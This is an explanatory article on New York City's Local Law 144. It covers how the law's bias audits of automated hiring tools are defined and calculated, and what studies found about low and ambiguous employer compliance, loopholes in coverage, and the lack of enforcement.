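# What New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools show about third-party AI auditing

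## What the New York City law requires and how its numbers are calculated

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring and promotion tools. Employers and employment agencies may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, a summary of the results is on a public website, and candidates have been told that software will assess them. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It was the first law to set up third-party audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study that included interviews with 17 experts and practitioners working within the new system.

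Most employers that use such software lease it from the vendor that builds and maintains it. These products may rank applicants by how well their cover letters match the job description, estimate their technical skills, or score a personality test. A recruiter who has the output then decides whom to call.

A third-party auditor is an outsider with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. Finance and environmental regulation already rely on such auditors, but Groves and colleagues point out that audits in those fields also depend on standards for the auditors' work, duties to publish, and an oversight body that deals with malpractice. New York adopted a fairly light version of this system. The city requires an outside auditor and publication, but it does not license auditors and created no body to oversee them.

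### From the bill to the final rules

The law came out of a longer campaign by civil rights advocates over the city government's own use of algorithms. Attention moved to commercial products in early 2020, when Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored a bill on hiring software (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The Council passed it on 10 November 2021. The mayor neither approved nor disapproved it within thirty days, so it became law that December and took effect on 1 January 2023.

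The Council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (the Department), which also enforces the law. The Department published a first draft of the rules on 23 September 2022, a second on 23 December, and the final rules on 6 April 2023. It held a public hearing after each draft. The start of enforcement moved twice, from 1 January to 15 April 2023 and then to 5 July. The law firm Crowell recorded both postponements in its client alerts, *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023) and *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law* (2023).

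Some of the rule's most consequential provisions were added after public comment. The Department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists the changes made after each round of comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. The second draft narrowed the definition of the tools, barred auditors with a financial interest, and introduced a new calculation for tools that score candidates. The final version added the option to leave very small groups out of the calculation.

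The 2023 rules are still in force. The Department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, shows no later version, and its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists planned rule changes for the year ending June 2027, includes none for hiring tools. The Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

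### Which tools and employers fall under the law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* calls the software it covers an "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. The term includes any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The definition excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters.

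The Department then gave both parts of this definition a narrower technical meaning. Software meets the definition only if it generates a prediction or a classification and a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their weights. A points scheme whose weights a manager sets by hand is therefore exempt. Groves and colleagues observe that it is exempt even if the manager chose the weights in order to discriminate.

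For "substantially assist or replace", the rules contain three alternative tests. An employer that meets any one of them needs an audit:

1. The employer relies solely on the simplified output and considers no other factor.
2. The employer uses the output as one of a set of criteria and gives it more weight than any other criterion in the set.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions derived from other factors, including human decision-making.

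Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to a tool's résumé score and 30% each to an interview and a work sample. The tool meets the second test because its score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the employer weights all three equally, the score no longer outweighs the others, and the law stops covering the tool even though the software is unchanged. Neither Groves and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues knew of a product that fully replaces the human decision, so in practice coverage depends on how an employer organises its hiring. Two employers with the same software can reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies, and each decides for itself, which matters for understanding why so few audits appeared.

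The Department explained in its question-and-answer guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law also requires the job to be located at an office in New York City, at least part time, or to be a fully remote job associated with such an office. But if an employment agency in the city uses the tool, the law applies wherever the job is. The law covers screening at any stage, not just the final offer, but only people who have applied for a specific position count as candidates. A recruiter who uses software to search old résumés for people to invite to apply therefore needs neither an audit nor a notice.

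All these duties bind employers and employment agencies but not vendors, although vendors hold the software and often much of the data. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to jurisdiction, because a city can regulate employers within its limits but the developers are unlikely to be legally based there. A vendor may still hire an independent auditor to audit its tool and share the result with its customers, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit took place.

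### Audit, publication, notice and penalties

An employer may not use a tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. The Department's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The rules exclude anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, at any point during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition does not require auditors to demonstrate competence, and the Department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

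Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date and a summary of its results in the employment section of its website, or link to them from there. The summary must state the source of the data, the number of candidates in each group, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people left out of the calculation because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and must keep all of this information up for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The city has no central repository, so anyone looking for the audits has to check each employer separately.

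Employers must also give candidates who live in the city a transparency notice at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice states that an automated tool will assess them, lists the qualifications and characteristics the tool will consider, and explains how to request an alternative process or a disability accommodation. The employer does not have to grant an alternative unless another law requires it. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in its 2022 fiscal year, objected to the ten-day wait in its comment on the Department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the second draft of the rules. But under the Department's guidance, one general notice on the employer's website is enough. Ten business days after posting it, the employer may use the tool for any vacancy, including ones it has not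 yet advertised.

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. The Department proposed penalties of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 from the third onwards. A schedule took effect on 5 August 2022, in a rule that also covered foie gras and cinema captions (*Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022)). Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for a year at $547,500 ($1,500 for each of 365 days). They add that the text doesn't specify whether violations accumulate by system, by applicant or by job posting, so the total penalty for non-compliance is hard to estimate with much confidence.

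### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

A bias audit under the law is, at its minimum, a small set of divisions. Where a tool advances some candidates and rejects others, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = candidates in the group who advance ÷ all candidates in the group

Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, the value that splits the candidates into a higher and a lower half, and calculates a scoring rate:

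scoring rate = candidates in the group who score above the median ÷ all candidates in the group

Either rate then goes into the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

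That result is exactly at the best-known threshold in American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact (also called disparate impact), meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. If 39 women advanced instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78, below the threshold.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, uses to decide which selection procedures to examine more closely. An employer may have a lawful justification for a ratio below 0.8, and a discrimination claim can still succeed when the ratio is higher. Critics cited by Groves and colleagues regard the figure as an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise with no empirical basis. Employers and developers still have strong reasons to aim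 for it, since a lower ratio invites scrutiny. How much federal scrutiny they now face is less certain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Commission, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact protection itself.

The auditor has to make the comparison three times over: between the sexes, between racial and ethnic groups, and between the combinations of the two, such as Black women or Asian men. The groups are those that employers already use in their federal workforce reports. Age, disability and religion play no part. The Department illustrated the method with an invented employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". In these rows from its example, men and women are compared with each other, and the combined groups with the best-scoring combined group:

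| Group | Candidates | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 12 | 50% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

This tool passes the four-fifths test when candidates are grouped by sex alone. When they are grouped by both sex and race or ethnicity, Asian women score above the median at a third of the rate of Hispanic men. But the Asian women's 25% rate represents only three people, and a fourth scoring above the median would have raised their ratio to 0.44. The scoring rate also ignores how far each candidate's score is from the median, a simplification that mathematicians have since examined closely.

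An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, because one or two selections can change a small group's ratio substantially. In another of the Department's invented examples, a résumé screener selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. These 17 women are well under 2% of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The summary must then justify the omission and still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

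### Which data the auditor may use

An impact ratio depends on whose records go into it. The rules start from historical data, the records of a tool's actual use on candidates. These records may come from the employer alone or be pooled from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it has given the auditor its own historical data or has never used the tool before. The Department's guidance does not require the contributing companies to have hired for the same kind of position, so a single ratio may combine applicants for warehouse work with applicants for accounting jobs.

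Test data means any other data used for an audit, such as résumés assembled for the purpose. An employer may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and the summary must then explain why and describe how the test data was obtained. In the Department's examples, an employment agency whose six months of records are insufficient may use test data or add its records to a pool. An employer with three years of statistically significant records may pool them or have them audited alone, but it may not use test data.

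The Department set no standard for statistical significance, so the auditor decides what counts. It also set no requirements for the content of test data. Many employers do not know the sex or race of their applicants, and software can guess both from names or other details, but the Department does not allow audits to use demographic data inferred this way. An employer without real demographic records therefore relies on other employers' data or on test data. In either case, an applicant may learn little from the published ratio about how the tool has treated people who applied to that employer.

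### No pass mark and no duty to repair

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 whatever the audit finds. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not include the four-fifths rule. The Department confirmed in its guidance that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". If the employer in the invented "culture fit" example published its impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women on time and gave proper notice, it would have met its obligations and could keep using the tool.

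Federal, state and city laws against hiring discrimination still apply, and the Department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 also preserves any right a candidate already has to sue. An audit can therefore reveal a disparity that another authority may pursue, but the Department itself enforces only the requirements to conduct the audit, publish the results and give notice.

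### How publication would reduce bias

The law sets no limit on the results, so any reduction in bias has to come from people who read them or from employers who expect them to be read. The Council did not state this reasoning in the law. Groves et al. and Wright et al. reconstruct it similarly, as a theory that relies on applicants, reputation and a market for audits.

Applicants learn about the tool from the notice and the published summary. Someone who sees that it advances people like them less often can apply elsewhere, but only if they find the summary, understand an impact ratio and have other jobs to apply for. Since the employer may refuse an alternative process, often their only choice is whether to apply at all. They also have nothing to compare the ratio with, because no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers. One commenter on the Department's second draft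 complained that a recruiter who rejects a CV after ten seconds leaves no record that anyone could audit.

Concern for reputation could influence employers even if few applicants read the audit results. If journalists, researchers or advocacy groups can compare employers' ratios, a poor ratio embarrasses the employer and gives it a reason to press its vendor for a fairer product or buy another one. The law doesn't directly regulate vendors, so this commercial pressure is the main way it could affect how they build their tools. The pressure works only if the figures are easy to find and broadly comparable, which is less likely because there is no repository for them and the law allows latitude over the data used.

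The market for audits is the slowest of these mechanisms. Every covered employer needs an audit each year, which creates steady demand for a new profession, and the hope is that auditors will develop better methods and spread them from client to client. The Department gave a similar reason for leaving test data unregulated, which was to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices". But the client usually pays for its own audit. In January 2023 another commenter on the draft rules warned that AI auditors are an industry with economic interests, and asked the Department to regulate them as other fields regulate their auditors. The final rules kept the independence test and added no standards of practice.

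Publication also carries a legal risk. An impact ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for a discrimination claim, which can cost an employer far more than the city's fines, and Wright and colleagues found no federal guidance that would protect an employer for having published it. Employers with low ratios therefore have the most to lose by posting their figures, even though applicants most need to see them.

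## Searches for published audits: how many employers complied

Because there was no central repository, researchers and journalists had to look for published audits themselves. The first searches, in the summer of 2023, found few. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, published in the Cybersecurity Law Report, Fleischer-Black could identify only five companies with public results by 13 September, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

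Wright and colleagues had found more in the pilot stage of *Null Compliance*. They began collecting examples a week after enforcement started and had 19 audit reports by early August, 14 from employers and five from vendors, which have no duty to publish. Civil society groups later crowdsourced their own list, which was largely identical. This suggests that neither search had missed many reports that were easy to find. Still, one search found five companies and another found 14 employers in the same summer, so any count of published audits partly reflects how hard people looked.

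### A search of 391 employers

The main study was more systematic. Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students from a large lecture course at Cornell University in New York State, offered them extra credit, and spent an hour training them to look for audits and notices as a job applicant might. From 24 October to 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for at most 30 minutes per employer. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers then removed the false positives. Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, wrote to the employers twice to ask for corrections. These letters turned up two audit reports that the search had missed.

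In total the researchers found 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a transparency notice:

| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports | Transparency notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings in New York City | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers published both documents, which leaves seven with an audit but no visible notice and two with a notice but no visible audit. The seven may well have complied, because an employer can send its notice by email or post, and the students never applied for a job, so they could not have received one. The two employers with only a notice are harder to excuse, because an employer that tells candidates it uses a covered tool should also have a public audit of that tool. But the students may have failed to find those audits.

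The sample does not represent New York employers in general. Wright and colleagues started with 568 employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022, then added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers from their own pilot. They dropped employers that had no presence in the United States or were far from New York, which left 511, and drew the 391 at random from those. Employers that hire Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs that require a degree. We can therefore learn little from the results about shops, warehouses or restaurants, where both the use of hiring software and the willingness to disclose it may differ.

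Adding the pilot employers also raised the count, since the researchers already knew that these employers had published audits. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would have kept about 11 of them, more than half the final count of employers with audits. Some of the 11 might have entered the sample anyway as recruiters of Cornell graduates. As a rough estimate, a sample drawn without the pilot list would have shown 2% to 5% of employers publishing an audit. The half-hour limit lowered the count, because a longer search would probably have found more audits.

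### Null compliance

These results do not establish that the compliance rate was 5% or that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Maurer (2024) came close to the second conclusion in *New York City AI Law Is a Bust*, an article published by the Society for Human Resource Management, writing that employers appeared to be "largely ignoring" the law.

An employer with no covered tool doesn't need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. If an employer's website shows no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that the public can't determine whether the employer complied, not that compliance is zero.

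Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for an empty search, and more than one may apply to the same employer:

1. The employer does not use an automated employment decision tool.
2. The employer uses one but does not know about the law.
3. The employer uses one and has decided that the law does not cover its system.
4. The employer accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor, or waiting for one, in what is a new industry.
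5. The employer has an audit and keeps it private to limit its legal risk.
6. The employer has an audit and sends candidates the notice by email or post.
7. The employer has published its documents in a place that is hard to find.

These employers are in different legal positions. One that uses no tool has done nothing wrong. It may have given up a tool because of the law, as one company in the study said it had done for its New York jobs, and supporters of the law could count that as a success. An employer that uses a covered tool without an audit is in breach, whether it is waiting for an auditor or has never heard of the law. So is one that hides a completed audit, which auditors say some of their clients have done. Employers may send the notice by email, but that can explain only a missing notice, since the audit summary must still be on the website. An audit that is hard to find on the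 website may also fall short, because the Department's rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place in the employment section.

The third reason is the hardest to assess from outside. An employer may have correctly concluded that its software's score carries no more weight than an interview, or it may have made that claim without good grounds to avoid an audit. Its website would look the same in both cases, so only someone with access to its hiring process could tell. Even the city may have had difficulty. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a state audit suggested that the Department's own reviews "may have missed legal deficiencies".

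### Why no compliance rate follows

A compliance rate is the share of covered employers that published an audit. The search provides a figure for the number that published one but not for the total number of covered employers.

The 5% in the table is a compliance rate only if all 391 employers in the sample used a covered tool. If the law covered half of them, or about 196, including all 18 that published audits, the rate would be 9%. If it covered a tenth, or about 39, again including those 18, the rate would be 46%. Wright and colleagues knew of no reliable figure for the share of employers that use such tools, so there was no good basis for choosing between these rates.

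The numerator is uncertain too, because some employers publish audits when they may not have to. One employer in the study posted a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software was not a covered tool. A company might publish as a precaution in case the law applies, or to look better than its competitors. Auditors also have a reason to sell their services to companies that don't need them. If the law covered 39 employers and four of the 18 that published did so voluntarily, the compliance rate would drop from 46% to 36%.

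The same gap prevents anyone from measuring whether the law reduces bias. If the published impact ratios improved from one year to the next, the tools might have become fairer, or employers with poor ratios might have stopped publishing. No one could tell which from the published audits alone. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing employment discrimination or increasing it.

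Null compliance also makes it hard for applicants to complain. To say that an audit was missing, someone who suspects that software rejected them would need to know that the employer used a tool and how much weight its output carried. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the Department when they published in June 2024.

### The count up to November 2024

The most complete count comes from *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team of six from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities. They tried to find every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024, rather than sampling employers, and found 44 audit reports containing 116 audits.

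Gerchick and colleagues count everything an organisation posted about one vendor's tools, from one auditor, in one year as a single audit report. They define an audit as the set of results for one tool and one type of job. In 2023, for example, the retailer Burlington posted separate documents on its use of tools from the vendor HireVue, one for allocation analysts and another for interns and new graduates. Both came from the same auditor, so they count as one audit report containing at least two audits.

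The 18 reports from 2023 and the 116 audits from 2024 are counted in different units, so they don't show that publication grew sixfold. The 116 audits came from just 31 organisations, some of them vendors. Wright and colleagues counted the 18 reports by employer, so they counted a vendor's report once for each employer that posted it. Those 18 reports were only 13 distinct documents.

Even 116 probably overstates the number of separate analyses. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in different employers' reports and call them "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to share some underlying calculations. This may be legal, because the law lets employers pool their data.

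The market for audits was also small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced over half the reports. No audit dealt only with promotion, and Wright and colleagues found no audits from employment agencies in their earlier search.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. They compared this with an industry report that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant tracking software. The gap doesn't show that 96% of these companies broke the law. Applicant tracking software stores and sorts applications. Many products also include automated scoring, but an employer may not use that feature or may give it too little weight for the law to apply. Some of these companies may also have no jobs in New York. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the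 law has made the use of hiring software visible to the public, which was much of its purpose.

### Renewals in the second year

The law requires a new audit every year, so most audits from 2023 should have had a successor by late 2024. Gerchick and colleagues found a successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. They found 19 reports from 2024 in total, and the other six came from organisations with no 2023 report in the collection. The 25 reports from 2023 covered only the half-year after the law took effect. The researchers stopped collecting in early November 2024, so they would have missed later reports, but there is no sign of the steady growth that an annual requirement might have produced.

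A missing renewal is better evidence of a violation than a missing first audit, because an employer that has already published an audit usually accepts that the law applies to it. But it is not proof, since the employer may have stopped using the tool or begun to give its score less weight. A report from December 2023 would not have been due for renewal when the search ended, and employers may have posted some renewals where the researchers did not look. Gerchick and colleagues cautiously describe "mixed adherence" to the annual requirement.

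Eight of the 13 renewals are listed under a product or its maker, such as Eightfold's matching model or the assessments sold by Bryq. The other five concern a named employer's use of a tool (Burlington, Citizens, JetBlue, Morgan Stanley and the law firm Sheppard Mullin). Vendors' customers need a current audit, so a vendor that can supply one can sell its tool more easily. This commercial interest may have kept audits going more reliably than employers' legal obligation did, although 13 reports are too few to be sure.

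Almost all the 2024 reports used the same auditor and the same kind of data as in 2023, and some appeared to use data from the same period. Others combined old and recent records or used only recent ones. An employer can therefore meet the annual deadline without telling applicants much about how the tool has performed since the last audit.

### Finding and understanding the documents

The Cornell students often failed to find anything in their half hour, after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of notices and 19 in search of audit reports. Employers that did publish put the documents in a website's footer, a careers FAQ, a drop-down menu or a downloadable PDF. Large companies' sites were particularly confusing because they contain many documents with similar names, including privacy notices, diversity reports, financial audits and audits of pay. Only 31% of the records students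 flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports.

The notices could be misleading too. Several apparent transparency notices that students found were statements that the company did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them alone. An applicant could be wrongly reassured by the second kind of statement. The law may still apply to a company that does not rely solely on a tool, because sole reliance is only one of the three ways to fall under it.

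Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct reports gave an ordinary applicant enough explanation to decide whether to apply. A typical report was a PDF with the names of the auditor, employer and vendor, followed by tables of rates and ratios. The rules do not require anyone to explain that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool collected and used. The searchers were trained and knew that the documents might exist, so applicants who have never heard of the law would probably have more trouble finding them.

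This is a serious problem for a law that depends on applicants reading the results. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study for general readers, points out that such laws require a lot of work from consumers. Most people won't do that work if it is difficult. Privacy policies pose a similar problem. Wright and colleagues cite research that found reading them all would take a person hundreds of hours a year.

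Professional researchers also had a hard time. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and putting the results into usable form. They looked through careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, and used search engines, refining their keywords as they learned how auditors phrase things. One of their better methods was to check auditors' websites, where finding one client's audit sometimes led to several others. A job applicant would have little reason to think of doing that.

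The audits' varied formats were another obstacle. Some audits were written reports, some were slide presentations, and others were web pages with the figures embedded in the text. The researchers wrote software to extract the tables and had to copy some by hand. A journalist comparing two employers' ratios would face the same work on a smaller scale.

### Overwritten and missing audits

Published audits also disappear. Around the start of 2024, Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors were posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. The team began saving permanent copies, but lost at least one report that was taken off the website before they could check their data. They had no proper copy, so they left it out, and their total of 44 is therefore lower than the number of reports they saw.

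In another case, an employer withdrew its report before the Cornell search began. Outsiders could question the withdrawal only because other researchers had archived the report, which contained impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. Wright and colleagues asked the employer about it but received no answer. The company may have stopped using the tool in New York, or it may have wanted to hide unfavourable figures.

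The archive in that case was a public tracker of the law's bias audits that ACLU staff started in 2023. It does part of the job of an official register, but relies on volunteers rather than a legal duty to file. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, lists the project as active but gives no total. The count by Gerchick and colleagues appears to be the latest, so it is unclear how many employers have published or renewed an audit since November 2024.

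Consumer Reports and both research teams recommend a central repository of audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the enforcement agency in a machine-readable format, and that the agency publish all of them on one page. Employers would also post each year's audit at a new, predictable address on their own sites and leave earlier audits up.

This would solve most of the problems with searching and archiving, but a missing audit would be as ambiguous in the repository as it is on an employer's website now, because employers that consider themselves outside the law would still file nothing. Wright and colleagues therefore also want the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would make it much harder for employers to decide that the law does not apply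 to them. The public would still need some way to learn which employers use such a system. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit before they deploy a tool, but this would help only if the agency checked for unregistered tools.

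## How employers explain publishing no audit

Most of the employers that have explained why they published no audit say that Local Law 144 does not apply to them. The evidence comes from a small survey in *Null Compliance*. After the Cornell students finished their search, Consumer Reports sent employers 387 follow-up emails and accepted answers from 19 December 2023 to 10 January 2024. Twenty-six employers completed the survey, and another 15 got in touch by email or phone. Twenty-three of the 26 said they were outside the law, and two of the other three supplied an audit report. One company, apparently the third, said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply with the law.

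The survey is weak evidence of how common each explanation is. Only 26 of the emails, or 7%, got a reply, employers with something to hide had little reason to answer, and nobody checked the answers. An employer that says the law does not apply might have no hiring software, give its software little weight, or have no jobs in the city. Almost a third of the employers in the search had no New York openings at the time. So we can't count the 23 as having exploited a loophole. But the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge an employer's answer.

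### Deciding that a tool is outside the law

An employer may lawfully use a scoring tool without an audit if the score carries no more weight than some other criterion and does not overrule other conclusions. The exemption no longer applies if hiring managers in practice give the most weight to the score, but Consumer Reports points out that it is unclear how anyone would find out.

Equal weights in a formula can be misleading even when everyone is honest. Suppose an employer adds a tool's score to an interview score, each out of ten. If interviewers give nearly everyone a seven or an eight while the tool's scores run from one to ten, the tool determines most of the ranking. The rules compare the weights of the criteria but don't define "weight", which could mean the weight in the formula or the effect on the result.

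The law firm DLA Piper told clients in January 2026 to list all their hiring software and analyse how they weigh and use each tool's output. This advice is as useful to employers that want to avoid complying as it is to those that want to comply. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the definition "creates huge loopholes". Another said the first hurdle was that clients questioned whether an audit was a good use of resources.

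Some employers make a simpler argument, that they need no audit because people review the AI's rankings before making the final decision. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, says in Maurer's article for SHRM, the human resources association, that vendors and employers both argue this. Guru Sethupathy, co-founder of the auditing company FairNow, told Maurer that the law covers a tool only if it fully automates a decision, and that it is "very hard to dispute" an employer's claim that a human is involved somewhere in the process.

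An employer that skips the audit merely because a recruiter makes the final choice may be breaking the law without knowing it. Under the Department's rules, a tool is still covered if its score outweighs every other criterion or if the employer uses it to overrule a person's judgement. A recruiter who phones the ten highest-ranked applicants and considers nothing else is relying solely on the tool. Having a person in the process exempts the employer only if that person gives something else at least as much weight as the score. The argument that a person makes the decision is least convincing at the first stage of screening, where software may reject people before anyone has interviewed them.

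Excluding New York jobs is clearly lawful. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Are You Compliant with NYC's New Rules for Using AI* (2023) explains that coverage depends on where the job is, so a New Yorker who applies for a job outside the city gets no protection. A company can turn its tool off for New York jobs and keep using it everywhere else without an audit. Wright and colleagues still see this as a possible benefit, because they think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers ask whether they need these tools at all. But they add that no one knows whether the people who replace the software discriminate less.

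The employer that posted an audit beneath a long disclaimer chose a more cautious approach. If its summary is complete and up to date and candidates receive the notice, it has met the law's requirements whether or not they apply to its tool. The disclaimer presumably lets the employer stop publishing later, or argue in court that the software did not drive its decisions, without contradicting its own website.

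### Audits that employers kept private or took down

*Null Compliance* reports that several auditors described clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. An employer that does this and uses the tool for New York jobs is in breach, because publishing the audit is a condition of using the tool. An employer that disliked the results and dropped the tool before using it would not be in breach. The auditors' accounts show that some employers withhold audits, but not how many.

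Lawyers can also review an audit in private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel carry out a "privileged review" of their existing audits to find and fix gaps. Legal privilege generally protects confidential advice between lawyer and client from disclosure in a lawsuit. Such a review is lawful, but it can't replace the public summary.

Taking down a posted audit is harder to justify, because the rules require employers to keep the summary up for six months after they last use the tool. The employer that withdrew its report before the Cornell search may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it removed the summary before 24 October 2023, less than four months after enforcement began. The removal would be excused only if the employer had last used the tool for New York jobs before late April. Otherwise it would need to argue that the law had never covered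 its tool.

### How the scope came to be narrow

The wording that allows most of these ways to avoid publishing an audit was the main point of dispute when the Department wrote its rules. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments submitted in January 2023, in the final round of consultation. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven system developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Some of the researchers had themselves signed civil society comments. Few comments came from labour unions or other advocates for workers' rights, and few discussed in detail what the rules would mean for applicants.

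Civil society groups frequently asked the Department to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, because employers could nullify the law by declaring themselves outside it. Industry commenters wanted to keep the criterion, and it stayed. Vendors also asked for narrower definitions, exceptions and more control over the audits. One platform proposed replacing the independent auditor with an internal team, but the Department did not accept this. Some civil society groups wanted to revise the law and others wanted to scrap it. One local coalition opposed the law because it did not cover software that assigns work or disciplines employees.

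Industry had practical reasons for wanting a narrow scope. Fisher Phillips points out that the law applies to employers of every size, and cites estimates that more than 80% of human resources departments use some form of automated decision tool. If those estimates are right, a broad definition would have required most employers in the city to pay for an audit every year. Amanda Blair, a lawyer at the firm, told Maurer that the law already placed a "huge burden" on these departments, which had to understand their tools and work out whether the definition covered them. SHRM warned that disjointed rules could keep small and medium-sized businesses from using valuable tools. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow scope may even do some good, because it gives employers a reason to rely less on software.

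The cost to small businesses is a real concern, but it's a better argument for exempting small employers than for a test based on weights. The weighting test creates much of the burden Blair describes, since an employer must study its hiring process to find out whether it needs an audit. A rule covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants would apply to more employers, but any employer could tell at once whether it was covered.

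It is less clear how much of the narrow scope resulted from lobbying. Groves and colleagues' interviewees blamed the late addition of the "substantially assist" language, and those who knew the drafting process said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. But the phrase was already in the law that the City of New York passed in 2021. The Department couldn't remove it by writing rules, but it could have interpreted it broadly and chose a narrow reading instead. The Department had already narrowed the definition of the tools in its December 2022 draft, before anyone wrote the 46 comments. The comments show what each side wanted, and industry got much of what it asked for, but they can't show what caused the December change.

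### The fine and the lawsuit

An employer with a covered tool and a low impact ratio has a financial reason to break the law. Wright and colleagues calculated that the fine for one violation that continues all year is at most $547,500 (strictly $546,500, because the first day's penalty is at most $500), although a missing notice could double it. They say that the discrimination claims that might follow from publishing the ratio can cost much more.

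The only case they cite for this is weak support. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000, less than the maximum fine, to settle a case brought by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The case was also about software that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. New York's audits don't measure age, so a published audit would not have revealed those rejections.

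The incentive depends more on probabilities than on the maximum amounts. An employer that cared only about money would compare two expected costs:

cost of withholding = chance that the city imposes a fine × size of the fine

cost of publishing = increase in the chance of a lawsuit × cost of the lawsuit

Suppose that publishing a low ratio makes a $2 million lawsuit one percentage point more likely. Publishing then has an expected cost of $20,000. Withholding the audit would be cheaper as long as the chance of a fine was below about 3.7%, even if the fine was the maximum for a full year. The lawsuit figures are invented, but the actual chance of a fine looked very low. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025.

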